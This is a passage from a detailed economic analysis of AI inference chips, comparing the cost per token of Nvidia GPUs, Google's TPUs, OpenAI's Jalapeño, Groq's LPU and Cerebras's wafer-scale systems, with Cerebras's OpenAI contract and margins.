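If both chips do paid work only 70% of the time and their costs stay the same, the B200 earns $1.64 per kilowatt and the H100 $1.46. The B200's advantage shrinks from 54 cents to 18 because an idle B200 loses more rent per kilowatt than an idle H100. If a buyer has to pay more for a B200 than the largest cloud companies do, the H100 could earn more per kilowatt. The owner may also be able to sell the old GPU or move it to a site with spare power, so removing it from one building needn't end its economic life.

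Nvidia has an obvious interest in the idea that power is the limit. SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes Jensen Huang as saying that "performance per watt drives directly to revenues". This is true in a full data centre, but only if token prices hold up while everyone produces more tokens. According to a headline on SemiAnalysis' InferenceX site, Rubin offers 67 times better performance per dollar on agentic work, but only twice the annual profit per gigawatt. The headline doesn't name the older chip used for comparison. Many companies also couldn't get enough new GPUs in 2026, and an owner who can't replace an H100 has no reason to switch it off.

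### What better software does for old chips

Software can lower the cost per token without new hardware. Ibarra and colleagues found that at 200 tokens a second per user, a token on Rubin cost a fifth as much as on a GB200 with 2025 software, but a third as much as on a GB200 with July 2026 software. This implies that the GB200's cost per token fell by about 40% between the two software versions. At speeds up to 100 tokens a second, it fell by at least a quarter.

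Multi-token prediction is a widely used technique that uses the idle arithmetic units. The model predicts several tokens ahead and then checks them together, so each read of the weights can yield more than one token. In the first table, the H100 with 16 users uses only 3.3% of its arithmetic capacity. If each step yielded two correct tokens instead of one, its cost per million tokens would fall from $0.34 to about $0.17, ignoring the small added cost of making the predictions.

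Software gains are largest soon after a chip or a model is released. AMD's MI355X went from 20 to 2,256 tokens a second per GPU on DeepSeek V4 Pro in 26 days, but the first version of the software barely worked. The H200, from the same generation as the H100, didn't improve in one of InferenceX's tests over four months, because its software was already close to the chip's limit.

As with the A100, better software raises an old chip's earnings only if it helps that chip more than it helps newer ones. Recent software has helped newer chips more, so H100s become less competitive even when their cost per token is steady.

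Owners of GB200s and GB300s may fare better than H100 owners. Engineers had to rewrite the H100's fastest routines from scratch for the GB200 and GB300, so work on the newer chips did little for the H100. Rubin can run routines written for the GB200 and GB300, so programmers have a reason to keep improving code that those chips can use too. This incentive will probably last until Feynman, the generation after Rubin, which will need another large rewrite.

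## Google's TPU, OpenAI's Jalapeño and the Groq chip: programmable alternatives

Like Nvidia's newest GPUs, chips designed by Google, OpenAI and the start-up Groq can undercut an H100. These chips handle fewer kinds of work than a GPU but can still load any language model.

A programmable alternative to the GPU can lower the cost of a token because its designers can leave out functions that inference doesn't need and use the silicon and electricity for the ones it does. Its owner can also avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin. Nvidia could cancel the saving on margin by cutting its prices, but it would need a new chip design to match the saving from specialization.

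### Nvidia's margin in the price of a token

NVIDIA reported a gross margin of 75.0% in the quarter to July 2026, which means it spent $25 on manufacturing and other direct costs for every $100 of sales. It spent another $9 on operating expenses, which include chip design.

If $30,000 of the $40,000 price of the GPU in the earlier examples goes to Nvidia and the rest to the companies that make the server around it, Nvidia's gross profit is $22,500. The table shows what a token would cost if the supplier made less gross profit, with throughput, utilisation and running costs unchanged.

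| Supplier's gross margin | Price with share of server | Cost per million tokens, 3-year life | Cost per million tokens, 6-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | $40,000 | $0.84 | $0.53 |
| 50% | $25,000 | $0.57 | $0.37 |
| None | $17,500 | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Nvidia's margin makes up 44% to 49% of the cost of a token in this example, but no buyer can save all of that. Google and OpenAI pay partners such as Broadcom a margin to turn their designs into working chips (the 50% margin used here is only an illustration). Google and OpenAI also have to cover the one-time design cost. A $1 billion design programme adds $10,000 to the cost of each chip if the company makes 100,000 of them, but only $1,000 if it makes a million.

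A short life can cancel out the saving from a cheaper chip. If the $25,000 chip lasts three years, its tokens cost $0.57 per million, slightly more than those from the $40,000 GPU over six years. A chip that only one company uses is also harder to resell or rent out.

### Google's TPU

Google has designed TPUs, or tensor processing units, for more than a decade, and some have stayed in service for seven or eight years. Ironwood, the seventh generation, is the latest with published third-party inference results. Its main arithmetic unit is a grid of 256 by 256 cells. The chip loads weights into the grid and holds them there while the inputs flow through. Each cell multiplies an input by its weight and adds the result to a running sum from the cell before it, so the chip doesn't have to access memory between steps.

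The grid is efficient only when a model fills it. The attention heads in Llama 3 8B are 128 numbers wide, half the width of the grid, so the TPU can use at most 50% of its capacity on attention. With heads 64 numbers wide, it can use only 25%. GPUs work in smaller blocks and lose little efficiency on such models.

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares Ironwood with Nvidia's B200 and B300 on Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights. All three chips used 8-bit numbers and produced one token per step. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* separates Google's cost for an Ironwood chip, about $1.03 an hour, from a customer's cost. The published ratios between the chips imply that a customer pays about $1.21 an hour for Ironwood and that a B300 costs $2.26 an hour. The table uses those hourly costs.

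| Chip | Cost per hour | Cost per million tokens at 20 tokens a second per user | At 100 tokens a second per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ironwood, cost to Google | $1.03 | $0.031 | $0.154 |
| Ironwood, cost to a customer | $1.21 | $0.036 | $0.181 |
| B200 | $1.73 | $0.054 | $0.222 |
| B300 | $2.26 | $0.070 | $0.276 |

Ironwood's advantage comes mostly from its hourly cost, which is 30% lower for customers than a B200's. It produces only 5% more tokens than a B200 at the slower speed and about 14% fewer at the faster speed, where its tokens are cheaper only because of the lower hourly cost.

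Nvidia's margin is large enough to explain that difference. Of the B200's $1.73 an hour, $0.40 is running costs and $1.33 is hardware. If three-quarters of the hardware cost goes to Nvidia, and three-quarters of Nvidia's share is margin, the margin is $0.75 an hour. Without it, a B200 would cost $0.98, slightly less than Ironwood costs Google. But Broadcom designs Ironwood with Google, according to The Next Web's *Google splits its next TPU in two*, and Google's figure includes Broadcom's margin. The TPU is therefore probably somewhat cheaper to build as well.

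Customers pay Google only about 17% more per hour for a TPU than it costs Google to run. Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought outright.

The test favors Ironwood in some ways. Google's engineers had spent hundreds of hours tuning the software for this model. Ironwood also has no built-in support for 4-bit arithmetic, and Ibarra and colleagues find that Nvidia's GPUs keep the lead when they use it, though it reduces quality somewhat. A GB300 rack that separates prefill from decode also produces about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood at moderate response times. At the slow speed, Ironwood users waited 5.4 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.8 seconds on the B200.

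Google specialised its eighth generation of TPUs further, with the TPU 8t for training and the TPU 8i for inference. The 8i supports 4-bit numbers and has 384 megabytes of SRAM, three times as much as Ironwood. In a group of about a thousand chips, a message takes at most about seven hops instead of 16.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño

OpenAI (2026) announced its first chip, Jalapeño, in June 2026. OpenAI designed it for inference only, with Broadcom handling the silicon and Celestica the boards and racks. It can run any language model. TSMC manufactures it on a 3-nanometre process, according to TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

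The next table sets its specification beside that of Nvidia's Rubin, mostly with figures from Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*.

| | Jalapeño | Rubin, low-power setting |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit calculations per second | 13,400 trillion | 35,000 trillion |
| HBM bandwidth | 15.4 terabytes a second | 22 terabytes a second |
| Power | 700 watts | 1,800 watts |
| Calculations per second per watt | 19 trillion | 19 trillion |
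| Bandwidth per watt | 22 gigabytes a second | 12 gigabytes a second |

The two chips do the same amount of arithmetic per watt, but Jalapeño reads nearly twice as much memory per watt, which is what decode needs. OpenAI saved power by simplifying the route from memory to the arithmetic units. Each group of cores reads mainly from its own slice of HBM, while a GPU's requests travel through a larger shared system.

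On DeepSeek-R1, Jalapeño produced more tokens per megawatt than Rubin had in July, although Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño didn't. With a single user, Jalapeño exceeded 700 tokens a second. Its lead per megawatt can't come from a smaller profit margin, because that measure doesn't include prices. Rubin's software was still immature, though, which may explain some of the lead.

Shan and colleagues find Jalapeño and Rubin about equal per dollar. This is surprising because they also say Broadcom's margin is lower than Nvidia's. If both results hold at the same speeds, a megawatt of Jalapeños must cost more than a megawatt of Rubins, perhaps because it contains more HBM. A tie would put Jalapeño's cost near Rubin's $3.06 per million answer tokens on DeepSeek-R1 at 300 tokens a second per user.

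Shan and colleagues expect multi-token prediction to make Jalapeño's tokens three to five times cheaper. This looks generous, because Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) estimated in *Nvidia* in March that the usual gain is 1.5 to 2 extra tokens per step, which would make tokens at most three times cheaper.

OpenAI supplied the results. SemiAnalysis staff checked the runs in OpenAI's laboratory but didn't run their full set of tests. The prompts were only 8,000 tokens long, and SemiAnalysis has no results yet for long agent sessions, where Rubin had its largest lead over the GB300. On the other hand, the tests used the first version of the silicon, and a revised version should produce about 25% more output per watt.

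OpenAI announced Jalapeño without a price. It expected to run a limited number of systems in 2026 and more in 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026), and Shan and colleagues expect most of the output at the end of 2027. The next target is 100 megawatts, enough for roughly 80,000 chips, ignoring cooling, since a pair of racks with 128 chips and their host processors draws about 160 kilowatts.

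OpenAI still needs Nvidia and others for training. It is also well into designing a second generation of its own chip, which could shorten the first one's economic life just as Nvidia's new GPUs shorten the H100's. Design programmes can also fail. Shan and colleagues point out that Meta and Microsoft have worked on their own AI chips for much longer without success.

### Groq's chip and the number a model needs

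Google and OpenAI both kept HBM, but Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), keeps everything in SRAM. The current version, the LP30, has 500 megabytes of SRAM and reads it at 150 terabytes a second, according to CRN's *Nvidia Puts Groq LPU, Vera CPU And Bluefield-4 DPU Into New Data*. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of memory and reads it at 22 terabytes a second. The LP30's memory is about seven times as fast but less than a five-hundredth of the size.

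Groq also dropped most of the hardware that schedules work while a program runs. Its compiler, the software that turns a model into instructions, plans every calculation and transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle. Chips can then exchange small results with almost no waiting. In Erdil's formula, that waiting stops a group of GPUs from getting faster as it grows.

The LP30 can't use numbers smaller than 8 bits, as ServeTheHome (2026) reports, so each weight takes up at least one byte. The number of chips a model needs is then

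> chips = N × 1 byte ÷ 500 million bytes

The table applies this to four models and shows how many 288-gigabyte GPUs could hold the same 8-bit weights. Nvidia sells LP30s in a 256-chip rack called the Groq 3 LPX.

| Model | Weights | LP30 chips | LPX racks | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 | 1 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | 140 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 1,342 | 6 | 3 |
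| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 | 22 | 10 |

These chip counts don't include memory for conversations. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers each, so the KV cache for 100,000 tokens takes up 33 gigabytes, which requires another 66 chips. A full rack could hold the model and only one such conversation. The first Groq chip had even less memory, 230 megabytes, which More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* calls its only downside.

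Xie and colleagues estimate that about $1 million buys either 50 LP30s or 16 GPUs. If the GPUs are GB300s, they hold 184 times as much data as the LP30s, but the LP30s' combined read speed is 59 times as high. At $20,000 a chip, the LP30s needed for one copy of Kimi K3 would cost $112 million.

NVIDIA reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens a second for one user on Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, with a 100,000-token prompt. The speed was almost the same with a 10,000-token prompt.

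A whole rack decodes about 11,000 tokens a second on that model, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA’s Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026). If the rack costs $5.1 million and lasts six years, and the cost of capital is 10%, a million tokens cost $3.39 before electricity, even if the rack is never idle. That is about seven times the cost of a million answer tokens from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, on a GB300 running at a slow speed.

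### Why Nvidia paid $20 billion

In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to pay about $20 billion to license Groq's technology and hire most of its team, including founder Jonathan Ross and president Sunny Madra, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts the Groq 3 language processing unit* (2026). That is less than three weeks of Nvidia's revenue at its mid-2026 rate.

Groq's second-generation chip never reached the market because the links between chips couldn't run at the advertised speed. Patel and colleagues consider Groq's system uneconomical on its own for serving tokens at scale. But it reached speeds that GPUs can't, and some customers pay much more for fast answers.

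Samsung makes the LP30, and the chip needs no HBM, so it also doesn't compete with GPUs for Nvidia's allocation at TSMC or for scarce memory. Each one sold therefore adds to Nvidia's output in a year when buyers can't get enough GPUs. Patel and colleagues add that a licence avoided the long antitrust review that an outright purchase would have faced and probably failed.

Nvidia presented the LPX rack in March 2026, less than four months after the deal. In August it announced that the rack was in full production and that Nebius would be the first AI cloud to adopt it. A revised chip, the LP35, should follow in 2027 with support for 4-bit numbers. This would reduce the number of chips needed for Kimi K3 to about 3,000. After that, Nvidia plans the LP40, with dense memory stacked on the chip.

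### Dividing one answer between two kinds of chip

Nvidia sells the LPX as an addition to its Rubin racks, and the two split the work within each layer of a model. The GPUs handle attention, which reads each user's KV cache, because they have room for the caches. The LPX's SRAM chips handle the feed-forward network, which in many large models consists of the experts. This network uses only the weights, which all users share, and SRAM chips can read those very quickly.

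In the closest form of cooperation, an answer proceeds as follows.

1. The GPUs run prefill on the prompt and store its KV cache in their HBM.
2. To write a token, the GPUs compute attention for the first layer.
3. They send the result to the LPUs. For a model like Llama 3 70B this is 8,192 numbers, or 16 kilobytes, compared with gigabytes of KV cache.
4. The LPUs run the feed-forward network and send their result back.
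5. The two repeat this for every layer until the token is complete, and then start on the next token.

The operator splits the users into small batches so that neither kind of chip sits idle while the other works. The LPUs process one batch while the GPUs compute attention for another.

NVIDIA also describes two looser arrangements. In one, the GPUs do only prefill and send the KV cache to the LPUs, which do all the decoding. A 33-gigabyte cache takes about 0.16 seconds to send at 200 gigabytes a second, but the model and its conversations have to fit in the LPUs' SRAM. In the other, a small model on the LPUs drafts several tokens ahead and the full model on the GPUs checks them, so only the drafts travel between racks.

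In all three arrangements, the fast chip supplements the GPU. Adding LPUs makes the fastest service up to five times faster, as ServeTheHome reports from Nvidia's August presentation, but total throughput becomes less efficient as more of the work moves to them. An operator would therefore use only GPUs for cheap, slow tokens. Nvidia projects ten times the revenue per watt from combining GPUs and LPUs, but it assumes that customers will pay $45 and $150 per million tokens for the faster service.

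OpenAI chose not to assign prefill and decode to separate chips with Jalapeño, because the balance between the two stages changes all the time. Suppose an operator splits 100 equally fast chips evenly between them, and traffic shifts until prefill is 70% of the work. The prefill chips are then full, more than half of the decode capacity is idle, and the system produces only 71% of what a shared pool could, so each token costs 40% more. Shan and colleagues accept that separating the stages can still be better when demand is large and predictable.

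### Could fast chips keep old GPUs in work?

An H100 that is too slow for decode might still do prefill, which depends mostly on arithmetic. Its value for prefill is limited by the cost of doing the same work on a newer GPU. A GB300 costs $2.36 an hour and does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so an hour of prefill on an H100 is worth at most $0.94. After $0.40 in running costs, the owner keeps at most $0.54.

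At 4-bit precision, the GB300 does about 7.6 times as much arithmetic as an H100 does at 8-bit precision. An hour on an H100 is then worth only $0.31, less than it costs to run. Operators could therefore keep using old GPUs for this work only if customers want 8-bit quality.

Fast chips would also have to create enough prefill work to matter. If coding agents send prompts of 100,000 tokens and get answers of 5,000, an LPX rack that decodes 11,000 tokens a second finishes 2.2 answers a second, so the GPUs have to read 220,000 prompt tokens a second. For Gemma 4 31B, this takes about 14 H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed, or somewhat more with attention over such long prompts included. That is little GPU work for a rack that costs $5 million to create, and it would be even less if the GPUs kept the KV cache for the parts of a prompt that an agent sends repeatedly.

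Moving only the feed-forward network off an H100 doesn't help much either. In the Llama 3 8B example, the feed-forward weights fill about 11 of the model's 16 gigabytes. Without them, the H100 could hold 71 long conversations instead of 60, and its throughput would rise by 18%. The KV cache, which is most of the data the GPU reads, would stay on it.

The benefit should be larger for a model like Kimi K3, which is too big for a server of eight H100s. LPUs could hold most of its weights, leaving the H100s to compute attention. But this would cost $112 million, which could instead buy about 1,800 new GPUs, enough for some 300 copies of the model in a 4-bit format.

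An owner would also need a system that accepts old GPUs. Nvidia designed the LPX to work alongside Rubin. According to ABI Research, SambaNova, another maker of AI chips, announced a system with Intel in April 2026 that works with any GPU. Cerebras also has its own pairings.

Even where the parts are compatible, prefill would help only late in an H100's life. If its rent falls 18% a year from $2.74, it won't reach $0.94 for more than five years, and by then newer GPUs will probably have made prefill cheaper too.

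## Cerebras and OpenAI: the wafer-scale chip in commercial use

Cerebras, like Groq, keeps a model in SRAM instead of HBM, but its current wafer-scale chip, the WSE-3, has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, while Groq's LP30 has 500 megabytes. Cerebras builds the WSE-3 into a system called the CS-3, which it sells to some customers and rents to others through its own cloud. In December 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras. The contract and Cerebras's accounts show roughly what very fast tokens cost and how long customers will commit to paying for them.

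### How 84 fields become one chip

A factory makes chips by projecting a circuit pattern onto a round silicon wafer, one field of at most 858 square millimetres at a time. It normally saws the finished wafer into separate chips, but Cerebras leaves 84 identical fields joined in a 12-by-7 grid, with wires crossing the gaps where the saw would cut. The result is a single chip of 46,225 square millimetres, about the size of a dinner plate.

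Every wafer has defects. Makers of ordinary chips throw away the bad ones, but each Cerebras chip takes up a whole wafer, so Cerebras would have to throw away the whole wafer. It therefore divides the wafer into 970,000 very small cores and uses only 900,000, which leaves spares to replace the broken ones. Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras also orders new masks for the upper wiring layers of each batch, to route signals around that batch's defects. Nearly every wafer is then usable, though the extra masks add to its cost.

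About half of the area is SRAM. According to Cerebras's prospectus for its stock market listing in May 2026, the chip reads this memory at 21 petabytes (21 million gigabytes) a second, about 6,300 times as fast as an H100 reads its HBM. An H100 takes 4.8 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3 8B, while the WSE-3 takes less than a microsecond.

The WSE-3 performs 15.6 quadrillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers, the same as 16 H100s combined. (Cerebras advertises 125 quadrillion, which assumes the chip can skip seven of every eight calculations because they involve a zero.) By the earlier formula, an H100 has to serve 295 users before the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights. On the WSE-3 the figure is 0.74, so the cores don't have to wait for memory even with one user.

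By that formula, a lone user of Llama 3 8B could get nearly a million tokens a second. Real speeds are in the low thousands, because the model's layers have to run one after another and results take time to cross the wafer. GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model from OpenAI, runs on Cerebras at up to 2,000 tokens a second per user.

### Why large models need many wafers

Only 150 gigabytes a second can enter or leave the wafer, a sixth of what a Blackwell GPU exchanges with its neighbours. Cerebras can't easily add more links because all 84 fields must have the same pattern for their wires to meet. A link added at the wafer's edge would also appear in the 50 fields that don't touch the edge, where it would waste space.

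At that rate, refilling the SRAM takes 0.3 seconds, far too long to do for every token. The weights therefore have to stay on the wafer, so Cerebras splits models too big for one wafer across several, with some of the layers on each. Llama 3 70B takes up 140 gigabytes, so it needs four wafers with 20 layers each. The first wafer computes its layers and sends the result, about 16 kilobytes, to the second, and so on until the fourth produces the token. Sending so little data takes almost no time, but each transfer also adds a fixed delay, so the total delay grows with the number of wafers.

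Splitting a model this way doesn't speed up a single answer, because only one wafer works on it at any moment. To keep four wafers busy, the operator needs at least four users (or groups of users) at different stages, and each conversation also takes up SRAM. Llama 3 70B leaves 36 gigabytes of SRAM free across the four wafers, enough for one conversation of 100,000 tokens.

The table shows the fewest wafers that can hold some other models, leaving out the memory for conversations. It assumes 4-bit weights.

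| Model | Weights | Size | Wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | 800 GB | 19 |
| A model with 2 trillion weights | 2 trillion | 1,000 GB | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,490 GB | 34 |

Burke (2026) also writes in *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* that a model with two trillion weights would need 23 wafers, and counts this as an advantage over Groq, which would need about 2,000 chips.

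In May 2026 Xie and colleagues concluded that Cerebras could serve only fairly small models economically. The largest model in regular service on its public cloud had 120 billion weights, and Cerebras had withdrawn Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion, perhaps because they cost too much to run. The service also accepted at most 128,000 tokens per request. SemiAnalysis collected about 432,000 requests from coding agents and found that nearly half were longer than that.

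Three months later Cerebras was running GPT-5.6 Sol, which it calls a frontier model, at 750 tokens a second. That fits the prediction by Xie and colleagues that OpenAI's largest models would run at less than 1,000 tokens a second, at a high cost that OpenAI would have to recover by charging more. They also thought newer ways of compressing the KV cache, such as DeepSeek's, might make wafers attractive even for models with more than a trillion weights.

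### What the same money buys in GPUs

Xie and colleagues estimate that the parts for a CS-3 and its companion server cost $450,000. The bare wafer accounts for only about $20,000. Much of the rest is for the extra masks, custom cooling and power modules that Cerebras buys from Vicor. The companion server holds six terabytes of ordinary memory for KV caches, and higher memory prices have added $100,000 to the estimate since late 2025. Cerebras' *Form 8-K* (2026) for the second quarter lists HBM among the scarce components the company doesn't need, but the memory shortage has still raised its costs.

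Each wafer draws 25 kilowatts, and the heat comes from an area not much larger than half a sheet of paper. Cooling it takes about three times as much water per kilowatt as cooling Nvidia's GB200 rack, and the water has to arrive at about 21°C, while Nvidia's can be as warm as 45°C. A data centre for Nvidia racks can therefore rely on outside air for much of the year, while Cerebras's site in Oklahoma has a large chiller plant. These cooling requirements also limit who could use a second-hand CS-3. Xie and colleagues expect the next system, the CS-4, to need about as much water per kilowatt as Nvidia's racks.

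For DeepSeek V4, they compare 24 CS-3 systems with five GB300 racks, which would cost the same in total. If a GB300 rack costs about as much as the $3.9 million GB200 rack, a CS-3 sells for roughly $800,000. The next table compares the two purchases, again with 4-bit weights.

| | 24 CS-3 systems | 5 GB300 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 24 wafers | 360 GPUs |
| Main memory | 1.06 terabytes | 100 terabytes |
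| Memory left for conversations | 0.26 terabytes | 96 terabytes |
| Memory bandwidth | 504 petabytes a second | 2.9 petabytes a second |
| Power | 600 kilowatts | 450 kilowatts |

The power figure for the racks is based on the consumption per GPU in Nvidia's Kimi K3 test. The wafers have about 175 times the bandwidth of the racks, but the racks have room for several hundred times as many conversations.

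The cost of a token on the wafers depends on how many users they can serve at full speed. Suppose the 24 systems run at 750 tokens a second per user, the speed of GPT-5.6 Sol, and do only decode. Each system costs $800,000 plus $6 an hour for power and space, at the H100's hosting price per kilowatt. The cost of capital is 10%, and costs are spread over every hour of the year.

| Users at once | Tokens a second in total | Cost per million tokens, 4-year life | Cost per million tokens, 6-year life |
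|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | $309 | $240 |
| 24 | 18,000 | $12.89 | $9.99 |
| 100 | 75,000 | $3.09 | $2.40 |
| 240 | 180,000 | $1.29 | $1.00 |

A GB300 running at a slow speed produces a million answer tokens for $0.47, although that figure is for DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model. To match that cost over a six-year life, the wafers would need to serve about 500 users at once at full speed, which would leave only half a gigabyte of SRAM for each conversation. They are therefore unlikely to compete with GPUs on price when slow output is acceptable.

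On the figures in this section, a wafer's tokens cost more than a GPU's ordinary ones but may cost less than a GPU's fastest ones. SemiAnalysis puts the GB300's cost on DeepSeek V4 Pro at $2.10 per million tokens at 200 tokens a second per user. That figure counts prompt tokens as well as answer tokens. If prompts were eight times as long as answers, it would come to about $19 per million answer tokens. With only 13 users, the wafers' tokens would cost less than that and arrive nearly four times as fast, although the GPU's cost includes prefill and the wafers' doesn't.

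The gap is narrower for small models. One wafer can hold Llama 3 8B and 26 conversations of 8,000 tokens each. If each user got 2,000 tokens a second, the wafer would produce 52,000 a second in total. Fifteen GB300s cost about the same as the wafer and would produce 103,000 a second at 42 per user, or 68,000 at 190 per user. The wafer's tokens would cost up to about twice as much, for roughly ten to fifty times the speed. This assumes that all 26 users can get 2,000 tokens a second at once, but Cerebras advertises that speed for one user.

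### Why SRAM has stopped shrinking, and how a wafer ages

Cerebras's first wafer-scale chip had 18 gigabytes of SRAM and its second had 40. The third, the WSE-3, has only 10% more SRAM than the second, although its newer manufacturing process fits about 50% more transistors into the logic circuits. An SRAM cell usually stores one bit in six transistors, and when these are very small, random differences between them make the cell unreliable. SRAM cells are no smaller in TSMC's most common 3-nanometre process than in the 5-nanometre process Cerebras uses now, and Xie and colleagues expect no improvement from the next process either.

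Cerebras can therefore add SRAM only by taking area away from the cores. The CS-4, which is close to full production, keeps the WSE-3 and its 44 gigabytes but runs the chip faster with more power. CS-3 owners don't have to worry that the next model will have twice as much memory, as H100 owners did. Older Cerebras chips should therefore become outdated more slowly relative to newer ones.

But language models keep growing, and so does GPU memory. A GB300 has more than three times the H100's memory. Kimi K3 needs either six Rubin GPUs or 34 wafers, which would cost about $27 million. A CS-3 could also lose value if it were no longer fast enough to earn a premium. Cerebras is aiming for up to 10,000 tokens a second per user with the CS-5, which it plans to preview in early summer 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Customers who pay extra for speed would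 be the first to want the new system.

Stacking could bring a bigger change. Cerebras has shown a design that bonds a second wafer of dense memory onto the first, and is working with the optics company Ranovus on another that would carry data in and out as light. Either could remove one of the WSE-3's main weaknesses and quickly make existing systems seem outdated. Xie and colleagues doubt that Cerebras can do this soon, because bonding two whole wafers that heat up and expand is much harder than bonding small chips.

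### What customers pay for speed

Anthropic provides the clearest example of what customers pay for speed. Its Claude Opus 4.6 model had a fast mode that cost six times as much as the standard one and was supposed to be 2.5 times as fast. In April 2026, SemiAnalysis spent 80% of its AI budget, which had reached $10 million a year, on this mode. Many of its engineers refused to switch to Opus 4.7, a better model, because it had no fast mode.

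The standard mode ran at about 40 tokens a second. The fast mode ran at more than 100 at first, but by May it had slowed to about 70. Customers were still paying six times the price for 1.75 times the speed, so the premium survived a large drop in speed, at least for a few months. It is less clear whether the premium has lasted since then, and Xie and colleagues called the fast mode an increasingly bad deal.

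Operators can also earn this kind of premium with GPUs. In the H100 example with Llama 3 8B, cutting the batch from 60 users to 16 makes each user's tokens arrive 2.4 times as fast and raises the cost per token by 55%. At six times the price, nearly all of the price increase would be profit, which may be why Xie and colleagues believe that fast mode was Anthropic's most profitable product.

Cerebras has to sell speeds that other chips can't reach. In its prospectus, it claims up to 15 times the speed of leading GPU systems on popular open models. That lead may be smaller against newer chips. OpenAI's Jalapeño, which uses HBM, exceeded 700 tokens a second on DeepSeek-R1 with a single user, while GPT-5.6 Sol runs at 750 tokens a second on Cerebras. The models differ, and a Jalapeño serving many users would be slower, but the comparison matters because OpenAI is also Cerebras's most important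 customer.

Customers may also prefer a better model to a faster one. Codex-Spark is a small model that OpenAI trained on the output of its much larger GPT-5.3-Codex, and Xie and colleagues doubt that its tokens are worth $10 billion. They think customers might pay for very fast tokens of GPT-5.5's quality even a year later, when better models exist. They base this guess mainly on their own engineers' habits, but Cerebras's cloud revenue did grow 265% in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

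### The terms of the OpenAI contract

In January, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) put the contract at more than $10 billion, and Cerebras's prospectus later put it at more than $20 billion. Cerebras hosts the systems and delivers the 750 megawatts in stages from 2026 to 2028. OpenAI pays for each stage for three to four years and can extend that term to five. It can also order another 1,250 megawatts.

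OpenAI lent Cerebras $1 billion at 6% interest to help it get started. If Cerebras repays the loan by delivering computing capacity or hardware, it owes no interest. If the contract ends for any reason other than a serious breach by OpenAI, Cerebras may have to repay everything at once.

Cerebras also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, for 33.4 million shares at almost nothing each. OpenAI received 4.5 million of these with the loan. Another 5.6 million follow when Cerebras reaches a market value of $40 billion or OpenAI's payments reach a set level. The remaining 23.4 million depend on how much capacity Cerebras delivers, and some of those require OpenAI to take up its option for the extra 1,250 megawatts. The warrants are in effect a discount for OpenAI at the expense of Cerebras's other shareholders. Together they are worth $2.7 billion at the $82.02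 a share that Cerebras used at the end of 2025, or $6.2 billion at the $185 price in the May share sale.

At 25 kilowatts each, 750 megawatts could power at most 30,000 systems, which makes the $20 billion contract worth about $667,000 per system. Recovering $450,000 in parts per system over four years, with a 10% return, takes $142,000 a year, or $568,000 in total. On these terms, OpenAI's payments would cover the hardware even if nobody wanted it afterwards.

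OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for buildings and electricity, and Cerebras counts the reimbursement as revenue. At $6 an hour, these costs come to about $210,000 per system over four years. If the $20 billion includes them, only $457,000 is left for each system, which barely covers the parts. Cerebras's backlog at the end of 2025, nearly all of it from OpenAI, was $24.6 billion. If that figure includes the reimbursements, about $610,000 is left per system, slightly more than the hardware costs. That would leave little for designing the next chip. With fewer systems per megawatt, more would be left for each one.

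Cerebras's profit may therefore depend, as CoreWeave's does, on what it can earn after the first contract. Its accounts could obscure this for a while. If Cerebras depreciated each $450,000 system over six years, as CoreWeave does with its GPUs, $150,000 would remain on its books after a four-year stage, and $225,000 after a three-year one. For 30,000 systems, that is equipment with a book value of $4.5 billion to $6.75 billion and no customer, unless OpenAI extends. Depreciating the systems over four years would match the longest initial term and leave nothing to write off when that term ends.

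A used CS-3 would also be harder to sell than a used GPU. The buyer would need cold water and models that Cerebras's software can run, and only a handful of companies have experience with the system. But Cerebras has borrowed far less than CoreWeave, so losses on old systems would fall mostly on shareholders. At the end of June it had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, and its main debt was a loan from OpenAI. The parts for 30,000 systems would cost $13.5 billion, so Cerebras will need more money. *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company is looking at ways to raise it.

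### Why the gross margin fell from 45% to 14%

Cerebras's gross margin was 45% in the first quarter of 2026, according to GamesBeat's *Cerebras reports revenue up 92% and $14M net loss in first quarter*. It fell to 14% in the second quarter and rose to 20% in the third, below the 35.7% analysts had expected, according to Yicai's *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026). The table shows these margins, which follow US accounting rules, with the two largest unusual items.

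| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $193 million | $180 million | $211 million |
| Gross margin | 45% | 14% | 20% |
| Customer warrants, deducted from revenue | $2 million | $44 million | $36 million |
| Share-based pay, all departments | $10 million | $377 million | $155 million |

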